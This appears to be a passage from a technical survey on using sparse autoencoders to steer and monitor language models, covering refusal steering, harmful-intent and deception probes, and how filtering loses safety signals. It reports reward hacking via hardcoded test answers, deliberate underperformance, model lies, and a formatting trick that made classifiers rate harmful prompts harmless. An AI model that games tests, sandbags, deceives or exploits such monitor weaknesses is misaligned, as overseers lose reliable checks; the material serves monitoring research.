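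By the error-restoring identity, if the feature is normally inactive, clamping it at 12 adds 12 times its direction to the activation. The rest of h is still there, so these losses don't come from a poor reconstruction, but the later layers may not be able to use it after such a large push. The system prompt reduced the model's abilities less and stopped slightly more jailbreaks. However, it made the model refuse 55% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include questions like how to "kill" a Python process, compared with 46% for the stronger clamp.

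O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious. Other researchers train generative models to repair steered activations. A later section compares this approach with SAE filters.

Basu, Patel and colleagues had the opposite problem in *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), a clinical study in which editing SAE features had no effect. They gave 400 patient cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of the cases contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model missed 79 of the hazards, although a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and clamped the top 20 to their average strength on the hazards the model had caught. This corrected none of the 79 misses and disrupted none of the 65 correct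 detections. Neither doubling the strength nor clamping random features instead made any difference.

Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the change, but the SAE is at least as likely an explanation. They trained it on 62,662 tokens, roughly 800 times fewer than O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby used for their medical SAEs. An average of 1,455 features were also active on each token, so the 20 clamped features were probably a small part of each activation.

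Other changes to a single layer did affect the same model. At the highest strength, adding a vector for the difference between caught and missed hazards in layer 23 corrected 19 misses and disrupted 4 correct detections. The SAE was in layer 14, which left more layers in which the model could compensate. A better method of reading the model's answers also reduced the misses from 79 to 39, so many of the supposed errors needed no correction. The study therefore provides little evidence about what a well-trained SAE could do, but it shows that features can be strongly associated with a hazard and still give no control over the model's answer.

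### Predicting side effects

Trying every feature on a full set of benchmarks is expensive. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap statistics could identify troublesome features in advance. Duan took 300 features from each of four models and added each feature's direction, at strength 1, to the activation at the last token. Two measurements described the result:

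stability = average cosine between the change in output in each context and the average change

collateral = number of later-layer features that moved by more than 0.05 ÷ size of the change in output

(The cosine ignores sign, and the output here means the model's raw scores for each possible next token.)

The predictors include how close a feature's direction is to others in the dictionary, which features it tends to fire with, and how strongly its direction directly affects the output scores. We can expect these to work because a small push along a direction d changes a later feature by roughly the strength of the push times the dot product of d with the direction that feature is sensitive to. A direction that overlaps with many others will therefore tend to move many later features.

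The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.63 with the measured number of disturbed features, depending on the model. In all four models, they were more accurate than predictions based on how often or how strongly a feature fires. Duan then ranked unseen features by predicted cleanness and steered with the best and worst on new text.

| Model | Stability, best and worst | Collateral, best and worst |
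|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Only GPT-2 improved on both measures, and its improvement on the collateral measure is not significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, the best features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features per unit of effect, but their stability was only 0.22, so the same push changed the output quite differently from one context to another. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so an operator would have to refit the method for each model and dictionary.

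The experiment doesn't show that screening would have prevented losses like those in Phi-3 Mini. Duan steered much less strongly than O'Brien and colleagues and didn't run ability benchmarks. In GPT-2, the advantage on the collateral measure had already weakened at twice the original steering strength. That measure counts only movement in the features of a later SAE, so it would miss side effects in the part of the activations that SAE doesn't reconstruct.

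### Training dictionaries on the model's output

If full replacement harms predictions because SAEs learn to copy activations, an obvious remedy is to train them to preserve predictions instead. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this by inserting ĥ into the frozen model during training and minimising

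loss = KL divergence between the original and filtered predictions + sparsity penalty

In GPT-2 small, fully replacing activations with the output of an end-to-end SAE raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as doing so with an ordinary SAE that had the same number of active features. Keeping the increase in loss to 0.145 took 69 active features per token with an ordinary SAE and 28 with an end-to-end SAE.

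The improvement had a drawback. The end-to-end SAE reconstructed activations much worse, both at its own layer and at every later one. The model was reaching similar predictions through different internal states, and perhaps through different computations. The features also varied from one training run to another. A second version therefore adds a term for the later layers:

extra term = β × average squared difference between original and filtered activations in the later layers

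Here β is the weight of the term. This version used 37 active features at a loss increase of 0.125, and its activations in the last layers were about as close to the originals as those with an ordinary SAE. Both versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary SAE. Giglemiani and colleagues report that Lee and Heimersheim later found that individual end-to-end features affected GPT-2's output no more strongly than ordinary ones. The gain may therefore come from how the features work together.

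Training an SAE on predictions rewards it for keeping whatever changes the next token on ordinary text and lets it drop the rest. Braun and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and give an example of a direction with little effect on the output that an ordinary SAE represents faithfully and their second version doesn't. This could be a problem for safety, because the SAE might also drop a faint internal sign of deception if it rarely affects the output. An SAE trained end to end could therefore be a better live filter but a worse input for a monitor.

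### Skipping inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly

Another remedy keeps the ordinary SAE and applies it only where it works well. Chatzoudis and colleagues built such a gate for VS2 (Visual Sparse Steering), their method for improving CLIP's classification without labels. VS2 amplifies all the active features of an image and keeps the original embedding, so it is an error-restoring edit in which S contains every active feature. In this notation, with α for the strength of the edit, it computes

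new h = h + α(ĥ − b) = h + α(h − b) − αe

and then rescales the result to the length of h. Since b is close to the average embedding, α(h − b) exaggerates whatever makes the image unusual. The last term is an unwanted by-product of imperfect reconstruction, and its length is

length of αe = α × √FVU × distance of h from the mean

where FVU is the figure for this one image, not an average. Chatzoudis and colleagues present this as a guarantee of faithfulness. It is exact, but it follows directly from the definition of FVU, and it limits only the length of the error, not its direction.

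For example, let α be 1 and let h lie 10 units from the mean. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images, the average FVU was 0.21, which gives an error of length 4.6. On the bird photographs of CUB-200, the average FVU was 1.93, which gives an error of length 13.9, longer than the intended change.

The gate computes the FVU of each image and skips steering if the FVU exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold without labels, using a high percentile of the FVU on training images. The table shows CLIP's accuracy when a single SAE is used for all datasets and the threshold is set at the 99th percentile.

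| Images | No steering | Always steered | With the gate | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 100% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 45.8% | 51.9% | 7% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.5% | 79.7% | 78.8% | 24% |
| EuroSAT (satellite) | 31.6% | 30.8% | 31.6% | 86% |

The gate avoided losses of 3 to 6 points on birds, aircraft and scenes by hardly steering. It also lost most of the gain on Caltech101, where steering helped despite the poor reconstruction. An SAE trained on aircraft images would have raised accuracy on aircraft to 27.7%, so the gate does not replace an SAE that fits the data.

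Low FVU did not always mean that steering was safe. With a stricter threshold, the gate steered only the 54% of satellite images with the lowest FVU, and accuracy fell to 30.4%, lower than with no gate. The figures for another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, are inconsistent. At the loosest threshold, the gate skipped 0.66% of images, yet accuracy was 1.09 points lower than without it. Skipping 0.66% of images can change accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the two figures presumably come from different settings.

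Using this gate in a language model would create another problem if the steering is itself a safeguard. Jailbreaks are often unlike ordinary text, so an SAE may reconstruct their activations badly. A gate that falls back on the unsteered model would then turn off refusal steering for some of the prompts that most need it. A more cautious fallback would be to refuse or to send the prompt to another safeguard.

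### Reconstruction quality and feature effects

FVU may also be a poor guide to whether feature edits will have the expected effects. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (October 2026), Ma, Mei and Sala took the 16 strongest features for each prompt, removed different subsets of them from the activation, and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They kept the rest of the activation fixed, including the unexplained residual. They then tried to predict the effect of removing each subset by adding up the effects of removing its features individually.

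The additivity residual is the share of variance in behaviour that remains after fitting the best sum of individual effects. Suppose that either of two features alone raises a refusal score from 0 to 10, and both together raise it to 40. The scores for neither feature, each one alone, and both are then 0, 10, 10 and 40, with a variance of 225. The best additive model predicts −5, 15, 15 and 35, with an average squared error of 25. The additivity residual is therefore 25 ÷ 225, or about 11%.

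Ma and colleagues used six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B to check which quantity tracked two kinds of prediction error. Sign error is how often the additive model gets the direction of a change wrong. Selection regret is how far the subset it predicts to be best falls short of the actual best one. The table gives rank correlations across three simple language tasks.

| | Sign error | Selection regret |
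|---|---|---|
| FVU | −0.11 to −0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Additivity residual | 0.27 to 0.43 | 0.20 to 0.24 |

How well an SAE reconstructed a prompt's activation, as measured by FVU, therefore barely predicted how well its feature effects added up. The additivity residual was a better predictor, but part of its advantage is probably built in, because it comes from the same fitted model as the errors it predicts. The weak FVU result is less surprising given that the reconstruction error e was present in every subset, so a large error had no direct way to spoil the predictions. The result is compatible with the power law that Gao and colleagues found, which concerns full replacement, where a larger error does reach the later layers. FVU can help predict the damage from discarding e even if it doesn't predict the effect of editing features while keeping e.

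The effects of removing features that were already active were fairly predictable. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the additive model's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.98 with the measured effects. The effects of adding features were much less predictable. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama 3.1 8B and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 exam questions. The rank correlation was 0.59 when they added up individual effects and 0.78 when they also modelled pairs. An operator who wants to amplify several features at once therefore can't rely on tests of each feature alone, and 16 directions already form 120 pairs.

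## Monitoring filtered activations

A monitor reads activations without changing them, so filtering its input can't harm the model's abilities, but filtering can remove the signal the monitor needs. Researchers accept this risk because they hope filtering will also remove accidental cues, such as a punctuation pattern in the training examples, and so make the monitor more reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

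### Three kinds of probe

A raw probe is a linear probe on the whole activation h. A reconstruction probe takes ĥ as its input instead, both in training and in use, and its score is

w·ĥ + c = w·b + c + a₁(w·d₁) + a₂(w·d₂) + …

Every active feature can therefore contribute, with a weight set by how far its direction overlaps with w. A sparse probe is a form of selective filtering. It uses only k features, often the ones whose average strengths differ most between the two classes, and learns a separate weight u for each:

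score = u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ + … + uₖaₖ + c

Neither filtered probe has any information that h lacks. A sparse probe could still generalise better, because a probe with 16 weights is much less able to fit accidents of the training data than one with several thousand. It can also compute functions that a linear probe on h can't. For example, if a dictionary has one direction for +x and another for −x, the sum of the two strengths is |x|, which is not a linear function of x.

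### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this hope. They trained probes to detect prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model complies. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they put some harmful requests inside jailbreak texts and some inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request.

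The probes were trained on 4,046 examples and validated on 1,014 more of the same kind. The 3,850 out-of-distribution examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were not in the training data.

The raw probe, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. The reconstruction probes scored lower, by the amounts shown in the table.

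| SAE | Training | Same distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

An AUROC of 0.95 means that the harmless prompt scores higher than the harmful one in about 49 of every 1,000 pairs, compared with at most 1 in 1,000 for the raw probe.

Sparse probes also did worse. A probe on a single feature could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 features could, and it worked almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the probe on raw activations out of distribution. Smith and colleagues had predicted that the sparse probe would do better there. Tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

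### Why an ordinary test set hides the loss

AUROC can't exceed 1, so once a probe correctly orders nearly every pair of positive and negative examples, gaining or losing an extra cue barely changes the score.

Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ in two independent cues. Their averages are 2 apart on the first cue, which the dictionary can represent, and 1 apart on the second, which it can't. Within each class, both cues are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4. The raw probe adds the two cues, and the reconstruction probe uses only the first. On unfamiliar prompts, the gap on the first cue shrinks to 0.5, while the gap on the second stays at 1.

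| Prompts | AUROC, raw | AUROC, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.97 | 0.81 |

The probe margin has no such ceiling. On the familiar prompts it falls from 3 to 2, which reveals the loss without any unfamiliar data. (The next section divides real margins in this way.)

Another possible cause of the DeepMind results is that jailbreak texts are out of distribution for the SAE as well as for the probe. The SAE could then represent harmful intent on ordinary prompts but lose it on unusual ones. The improvement from tuning on chat data fits this explanation too. Under either explanation, an ordinary test set is a poor guide even for choosing an SAE. Here it would have favoured the original SAE, which lost slightly less than the chat-tuned one on familiar prompts but more on unfamiliar ones. However, Smith and colleagues give no error bars, and the difference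 between the two SAEs on familiar prompts is only 0.0006.

### A comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and perhaps an awkward one for an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse and raw probes on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. The tasks ranged from recognising basketball players to judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The researchers expected SAEs to help most where a raw probe has trouble learning the right direction, so they tested four difficult conditions:

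| Condition | What they varied |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of labels flipped |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 8 datasets with changes such as a new language or altered names |

The sparse probes used 16 or 128 features. Five other methods used raw activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on their principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

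Kantamneni and colleagues picked the best probing method on validation data and then measured it on the test data. They did this once with only the raw methods available and once with SAE probes added, so the difference shows what a practitioner would gain from having an SAE. Comparing the best SAE probe with the best raw probe on the test data would have favoured whichever kind of probe had more attempts.

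With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve performance with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. In the other two conditions, validation data is misleading, so the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

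A sensible choice of feature can fail on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a feature that responded to mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences, but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature was relevant to the task but represented a narrower concept than its label suggested.

Accidental cues explained less of the failure. For three tasks, a language model ranked eight features by relevance, and the researchers kept only the best-ranked ones. Using one feature instead of eight raised AUROC on unfamiliar inputs by 0.024 and 0.052 in two of the tasks, while the third seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar inputs. The ranking also used information about how the inputs would change, which the operator of a real monitor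 usually wouldn't have.

### Pooling features over a whole prompt

Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024, in work it presented as preliminary. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about bioweapons. Their best feature classifiers used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of reading only the last token.

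On synthetic prompts, classifiers using pooled features did as well as those using raw activations, or slightly better. The advantage was larger on prompts translated into other languages or encoded in unusual formats, where the AUROC was 0.96 with features and 0.90 with raw activations. On prompts written by people, the classifiers using raw activations did slightly better.

Max-pooling suits features because they are usually zero. If a feature has strengths 0, 0, 5 and 0 on four tokens, the maximum of 5 shows that its concept appeared somewhere. A single coordinate of a raw activation mixes many concepts, so its maximum may come from a token that has nothing to do with the task. Bricken and colleagues pooled raw activations in the same way for comparison, which Kantamneni and colleagues consider a weak baseline. They used an attention probe instead:

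score = sum over tokens of (token's weight × v·h at that token)

The token weights are positive, add up to 1 and depend on a second learned vector, so training determines which tokens count most. On a random subset of the datasets, pooling raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the comparison included attention probes on raw activations. More than half of the apparent benefit of features came from comparing a method that uses the whole prompt with one that uses a single token.

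The same caution applies to results from OpenAI. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared probes on pooled features with probes on raw last-token activations in GPT-4o. The feature probes were better at detecting harassment, violence and false answers to factual questions. They were worse at classifying the sentiment of film reviews when training data was scarce, probably because the last token's activation already contains most of that information. A third method, which adds a question about the monitored property after the text and probes the activation that follows, needed the least training data and generalised better than the feature probes, but it requires extra computation for every text.

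Tillman and Mossing also tested how well probes for harassment and violence generalised from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of the four cases, probes on pooled features generalised worse than the raw probe for the same performance on familiar data. This happened mainly when the language changed, where Anthropic had found that features did better. The difference may be because Anthropic trained its SAE on extra biology text, whereas OpenAI used no data related to the monitoring tasks.

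### Probes for deception

Losing a faint signal would matter most when monitoring for deception. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried SAE probes on deceptive behaviour in early 2025 and found that probes on raw activations did better.

A later comparison found little difference between the two kinds of probe, largely because both failed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and tested them on other kinds of lies. They used Gemma 2 27B and an SAE with 131,072 features. The table gives the AUROC of logistic regression.

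| Lie | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about what the model is | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pretending not to know the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Chance is 0.5, so only the first row shows useful detection. In the last row, the probes tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

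Moustafa and colleagues also trained a separate probe on part of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the answer was deceptive. These probes scored between 0.61 and 0.92, and their scores on raw activations and SAE features never differed by more than 0.03. The SAE therefore kept nearly all the signal these probes could use. The main difficulty was that probes trained on one kind of lie were poor at detecting another, and filtering did not fix that.

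### Newer dictionaries and monitors in use

Some of the weakness on unfamiliar inputs comes from how people train SAEs. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replaced a random 30% of the tokens in the training text with an ellipsis to break up words that often occur together. They used Matryoshka SAEs, a recent design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones to reduce absorption. On the eight unfamiliar datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, masking improved average probe performance by 1.5% in Pythia-160M and 2.4% in Gemma 2 2B. Probes on raw activations still performed better. The masked SAEs were better filters for monitoring here than the unmasked ones, even though their reconstructions explained slightly less variance.

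The newer Gemma Scope 2 SAEs can match raw activations on an easier task. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, built monitors that assign one of seven business topics, such as legal or healthcare, to every token of a response. They kept 150 features from each of ten layers and trained three types of small neural network on them. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma 3 4B. (F1 combines the share of a topic's tokens that the monitor finds with the share of its labels that are right.)

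| Monitor | Raw activations | Features chosen using labels | Features chosen by total strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 96.3 | 96.4 | 87.4 |
| Convolutional | 97.5 | 95.5 | 92.4 |
| Transformer | 94.9 | 95.0 | 91.8 |

Topics are probably among the easiest things for a dictionary to represent, but the choice of features still mattered a great deal, and it mattered more on text that Gemma wrote itself. The recurrent monitor assigned 95% of the tokens in that text to a topic the prompt had requested when it used features chosen with labels, and 69% when it used features chosen by total strength.

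The SAE's advantage was that it made the monitors smaller. For Gemma 3 4B, the monitors that read SAE features have 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, and those that read raw activations have 7.6 to 20.7 million. But the feature monitors also need the parts of the SAE encoder that compute their 1,500 features, which add 3.8 million parameters. With those included, the recurrent monitor is still less than a third of the size of its raw counterpart, but the convolutional one is only about a quarter smaller. The comparison also doesn't show that a learned dictionary is the best way to shrink the input, which would require controls such as a random dictionary.

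Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) is the clearest positive report from commercial use. The interpretability company used SAE probes to detect personal information in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents, and found that these probes generalised from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. However, Mallagundla and Patel cite later Goodfire guidance against using an SAE when the target concept is known in advance, as it usually is for a monitor.

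*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic jailbreak defence that uses raw activations. A linear probe applied to all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 selects which exchanges go to a second stage, where its score is averaged with that of a small separate classifier. On its own, the probe resisted attacks almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Finding flaws in datasets

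SAE features have been more useful for checking training data than for replacing the monitor's input. Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated their two classes seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have learned to treat questions as safe. They removed this and other formatting differences before running the main test. The raw probe's excellent score is therefore partly due to the SAE, because without the cleaning the probe might have learned those cues.

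Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw and measured its effect. In their synthetic data, a feature for academic formatting instructions strongly indicated a harmless prompt. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the feature classifier and the raw-activation classifier rated almost all of them harmless. An attack based on the most heavily weighted raw coordinates was much less effective. The features revealed a weakness that both classifiers shared, and an attacker with a similar dictionary could find it too.

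Kantamneni and colleagues used features to find two more dataset flaws. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a punctuation feature separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the labels were wrong. When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, their verdict differed from the label for 25% of the sentences.

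A raw probe can reveal the same flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues ran one over millions of tokens of general text and looked at where it scored highest, which again pointed to punctuation. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say this was considerably more work than looking up features that already had labels. They also expect this approach to miss the second or third most important cue, because a probe combines all its cues into one score. Neither method requires the finished monitor to use filtered activations.

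### What these tests measure

In a discussion of the results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that the DeepMind experiments provide little evidence about SAEs. Marks argued that sparse probes might not generalise better even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features. In this view, the experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers do better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE is.

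For example, suppose a perfect SAE represents harmful intent as 200 independent features. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, and its average is 0.2 higher on the harmful ones. A probe that adds all 200 features has an AUROC of 0.98, but one limited to 20 has an AUROC of 0.74, even though the SAE has lost no information.

Neel Nanda, who co-authored both the DeepMind study and the one by Kantamneni and colleagues, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent. He argued that if raw probes can do it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs, whether they learned the wrong concepts or the model has no concept of harmful intent. He was also pessimistic about SAEs because they had failed at other tasks and had known defects such as absorption.

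Marks's objection applies to sparse probes but not to reconstruction probes, which can use every feature. With a perfect SAE, ĥ would equal h, and a reconstruction probe would match the raw probe. The loss of 0.048 on unfamiliar prompts therefore comes from the SAE, and it is the more relevant result for anyone who wants to discard the unexplained residual. But it was measured only once, for one concept at one layer of one model.

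Marks thinks a fairer test would have a person decide which features a probe may use. This could help in cases like the earlier example of refusal and Hebrew script, where the labels alone aren't enough to identify the right feature. Marks and colleagues had already used this approach to remove gender from a classifier of people's occupations without examples that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later proved to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

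*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) supports choosing directions by meaning, although the experiment used no SAE. Yoo and Skapars trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios with Llama 3.1 8B. They split the activations into their 100 main directions of variation. A language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and rated how well the contrast between them would carry over to other settings. The two researchers kept the 19 highest-rated directions and retrained the probe on those alone.

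| Test | All of the activation | 19 chosen directions | Best found using test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On a third test, the ordinary probe scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The 19 directions with the most variance did much worse than the chosen ones on the two tests in the table. Choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help either, because those were the ones that failed to generalize. The filter worked because the language model selected directions by their meaning, which can't be determined from the variance or the training labels.

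## How much of a safety signal lies in the unexplained residual

DeepMind's reconstruction probes did worse than raw probes on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the residual e held part of the signal for harmful intent. But people can mean different things when they say that a signal is "in the residual":

- A probe can read the property from e.
- A probe can read it from e but not from the reconstruction ĥ.
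- The model uses what is in e to produce the behaviour.

Monitoring the SAE's reconstruction, ĥ, loses nothing if the property can be read from both ĥ and the residual, as it could be if the SAE merely shrank every activation. Someone who wants to switch off a behaviour by editing features needs to know what information the model uses, which they can't learn from a probe. Claims about monitoring and editing therefore need separate tests.

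### Splitting the margin of an existing probe

The cheapest test takes a probe that already works on raw activations and divides its score. Since h = ĥ + e, a fixed weight vector w gives

w·h = w·ĥ + w·e

Averaging within each class and subtracting divides the probe margin in the same way:

margin on h = margin on ĥ + margin on e

The last term is the probe's loss under full replacement, and a large value shows that much of the probe's signal comes from the residual e. The reconstruction ĥ may still contain the signal, because the same property can be encoded in both.

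Suppose the second and third axes of an activation are both +0.5 when a model is deceiving and −0.5 when it is honest, and the dictionary lacks the third axis. Probes with weights (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0) both have a margin of 2 on raw activations, but filtering halves the first probe's margin and leaves the second's unchanged. The two probes give identical scores on raw activations, so their accuracy there doesn't show which one filtering will weaken.

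Real probes vary in this way too. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trained logistic regression probes for truth with different penalties on large weights. All classified at least 98% of the training examples correctly. But going by the overlaps in the paper, the three penalised probes shared about 23, 18 and 4 of their top 30 SAE features with the unpenalised one. The margin split could therefore differ between two probes for the same property.

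The percentages can fall outside the range from 0 to 100. If the margin is −0.5 on ĥ and 2.5 on e, the total is 2 and the residual's share is 125%. A small share can still be enough for good detection if scores vary little within each class. With normally distributed scores, a margin of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.998 if the standard deviation within each class is 0.25, and 0.76 if it is 1.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar test for image inspection, in which an SAE feeds its reconstructions to an existing, unchanged defect detector. Without the reconstruction error, the detector kept 96% of its AUROC on average across 40 categories. This percentage understates the loss, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. A detector that starts at 0.87 and keeps 96% falls to about 0.835, losing nearly a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

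### Training fresh probes

Separate linear probes trained on the original activations h, the reconstruction ĥ and the residual e can test whether a signal is readable only from the residual. If the new probe on ĥ does as well as the one on h, the signal isn't confined to the residual, however the margin is split between ĥ and e. If the probe on ĥ fails and the one on e succeeds, that is evidence that the filter removes the signal in the form a linear probe can use, though a more flexible probe might still recover it from ĥ. The comparison should include unfamiliar inputs, since familiar ones can hide the loss.

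A probe's success on e also needs a control, because the probe can learn a cue that merely accompanies the property. Shi and colleagues describe a chess example in which probes scored 0.89 at detecting castling rights in a network with random weights. The network had learned nothing about chess, but castling rights depend partly on how many moves the players have made, and a network's activations can retain that information even when its weights are random.

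The size of the residual can't replace this test. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features, yet preserve different signals. The proof uses an example as small as this one. Let the activations for two inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE returns (1.5, 0) for the first input and gets the second right, while the other returns (0, 1.5) for the second and gets the first right. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per input. Now train a probe, with a penalty on large weights, to output 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. With the penalty set to 1, its output on the first input is

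x² ÷ (x² + 1)

where x is the value on the first axis. That is 0.5 for the raw activation and for the second SAE, but 0.69 for the first SAE. A probe for the second input is distorted by the other SAE instead.

Deshpande also trained SAEs to preserve the information that probes can read. An extra loss term penalizes differences between the predictions of probes fitted to the original activations h and those of probes fitted to the reconstructions ĥ, using random targets. On GPT-2 small, this reduced the average difference by 10.6% to 11.4% across three runs without making the reconstruction worse. The difference clearly shrank for about two thirds of the random targets.

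A second version lets the developer name a family of properties to protect, and it reduced the distortion of those properties by 25% on artificial data. A safety team could list the signals it already knows about, but this wouldn't protect a signal that nobody had thought to list.

A fresh probe adapts to the filtered data, but the language model's weights stay fixed, so none of these results shows what the model does with ĥ. The GPT-2 SAEs that preserved more probe signals did worse than ordinary ones on a task where the model must identify who receives something in a sentence.

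### Removing each part

Testing whether the model uses the residual requires changing the activation and watching the behaviour. The bluntest test is to replace the activation h with its reconstruction ĥ, which removes the residual. Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Marks and colleagues on how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. About 100 features explained most of the behaviour, but removing the residuals severely disrupted the model, so they contained something it needed. This damage doesn't show whether the residuals contained any particular signal, such as one for deception, because a model that can no longer write proper sentences will also stop deceiving people.

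A more precise test removes only the piece of the residual that a probe reads:

h − (w·e)w ÷ ‖w‖²

Let w be the probe's direction, ĥ the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation h, and e = h − ĥ the residual. Subtracting (w·e/‖w‖²)w from h changes the probe's score from w·h to w·ĥ and leaves every direction perpendicular to w alone. Using w·ĥ in place of w·e in this formula removes the reconstruction's contribution instead, and comparing the two edits shows which contribution affects the model's behaviour more. Replacing each contribution with its average is better than replacing it with zero, which also pushes every activation the same way and may change answers by itself. Changes of the same size along random directions make a suitable control.

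If removing part of the residual changes the model's behaviour, that part matters at that layer for those prompts. A result of no change is less conclusive, because the model may hold a second copy of the signal or compute it again later, or the probe could be reading a by-product that never influences the output.

Poor results from an SAE method are weaker evidence than any of these tests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, discusses a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B to answer in 32 languages. An ordinary difference of means scored 84.5 out of 100, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The SAE method added the residual back after each edit, so discarding the residual can't explain the gap. The two methods also acted at different layers.

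There is some direct evidence that the residual can matter for safety. In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that behaviour suppressed by holding chosen features fixed could return mainly through the residual.

### A reward-hacking probe

Tiwari and colleagues split the margin of a probe for reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by hardcoding the expected answers. The probe, from earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues, reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B. Tiwari and colleagues applied it to correct and hardcoded solutions, and used the Qwen Scope SAE for that layer.

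| Input to the probe | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 3.84 | 100% |
| Reconstruction | 1.00 | 26% |
| Unexplained residual | 2.84 | 74% |

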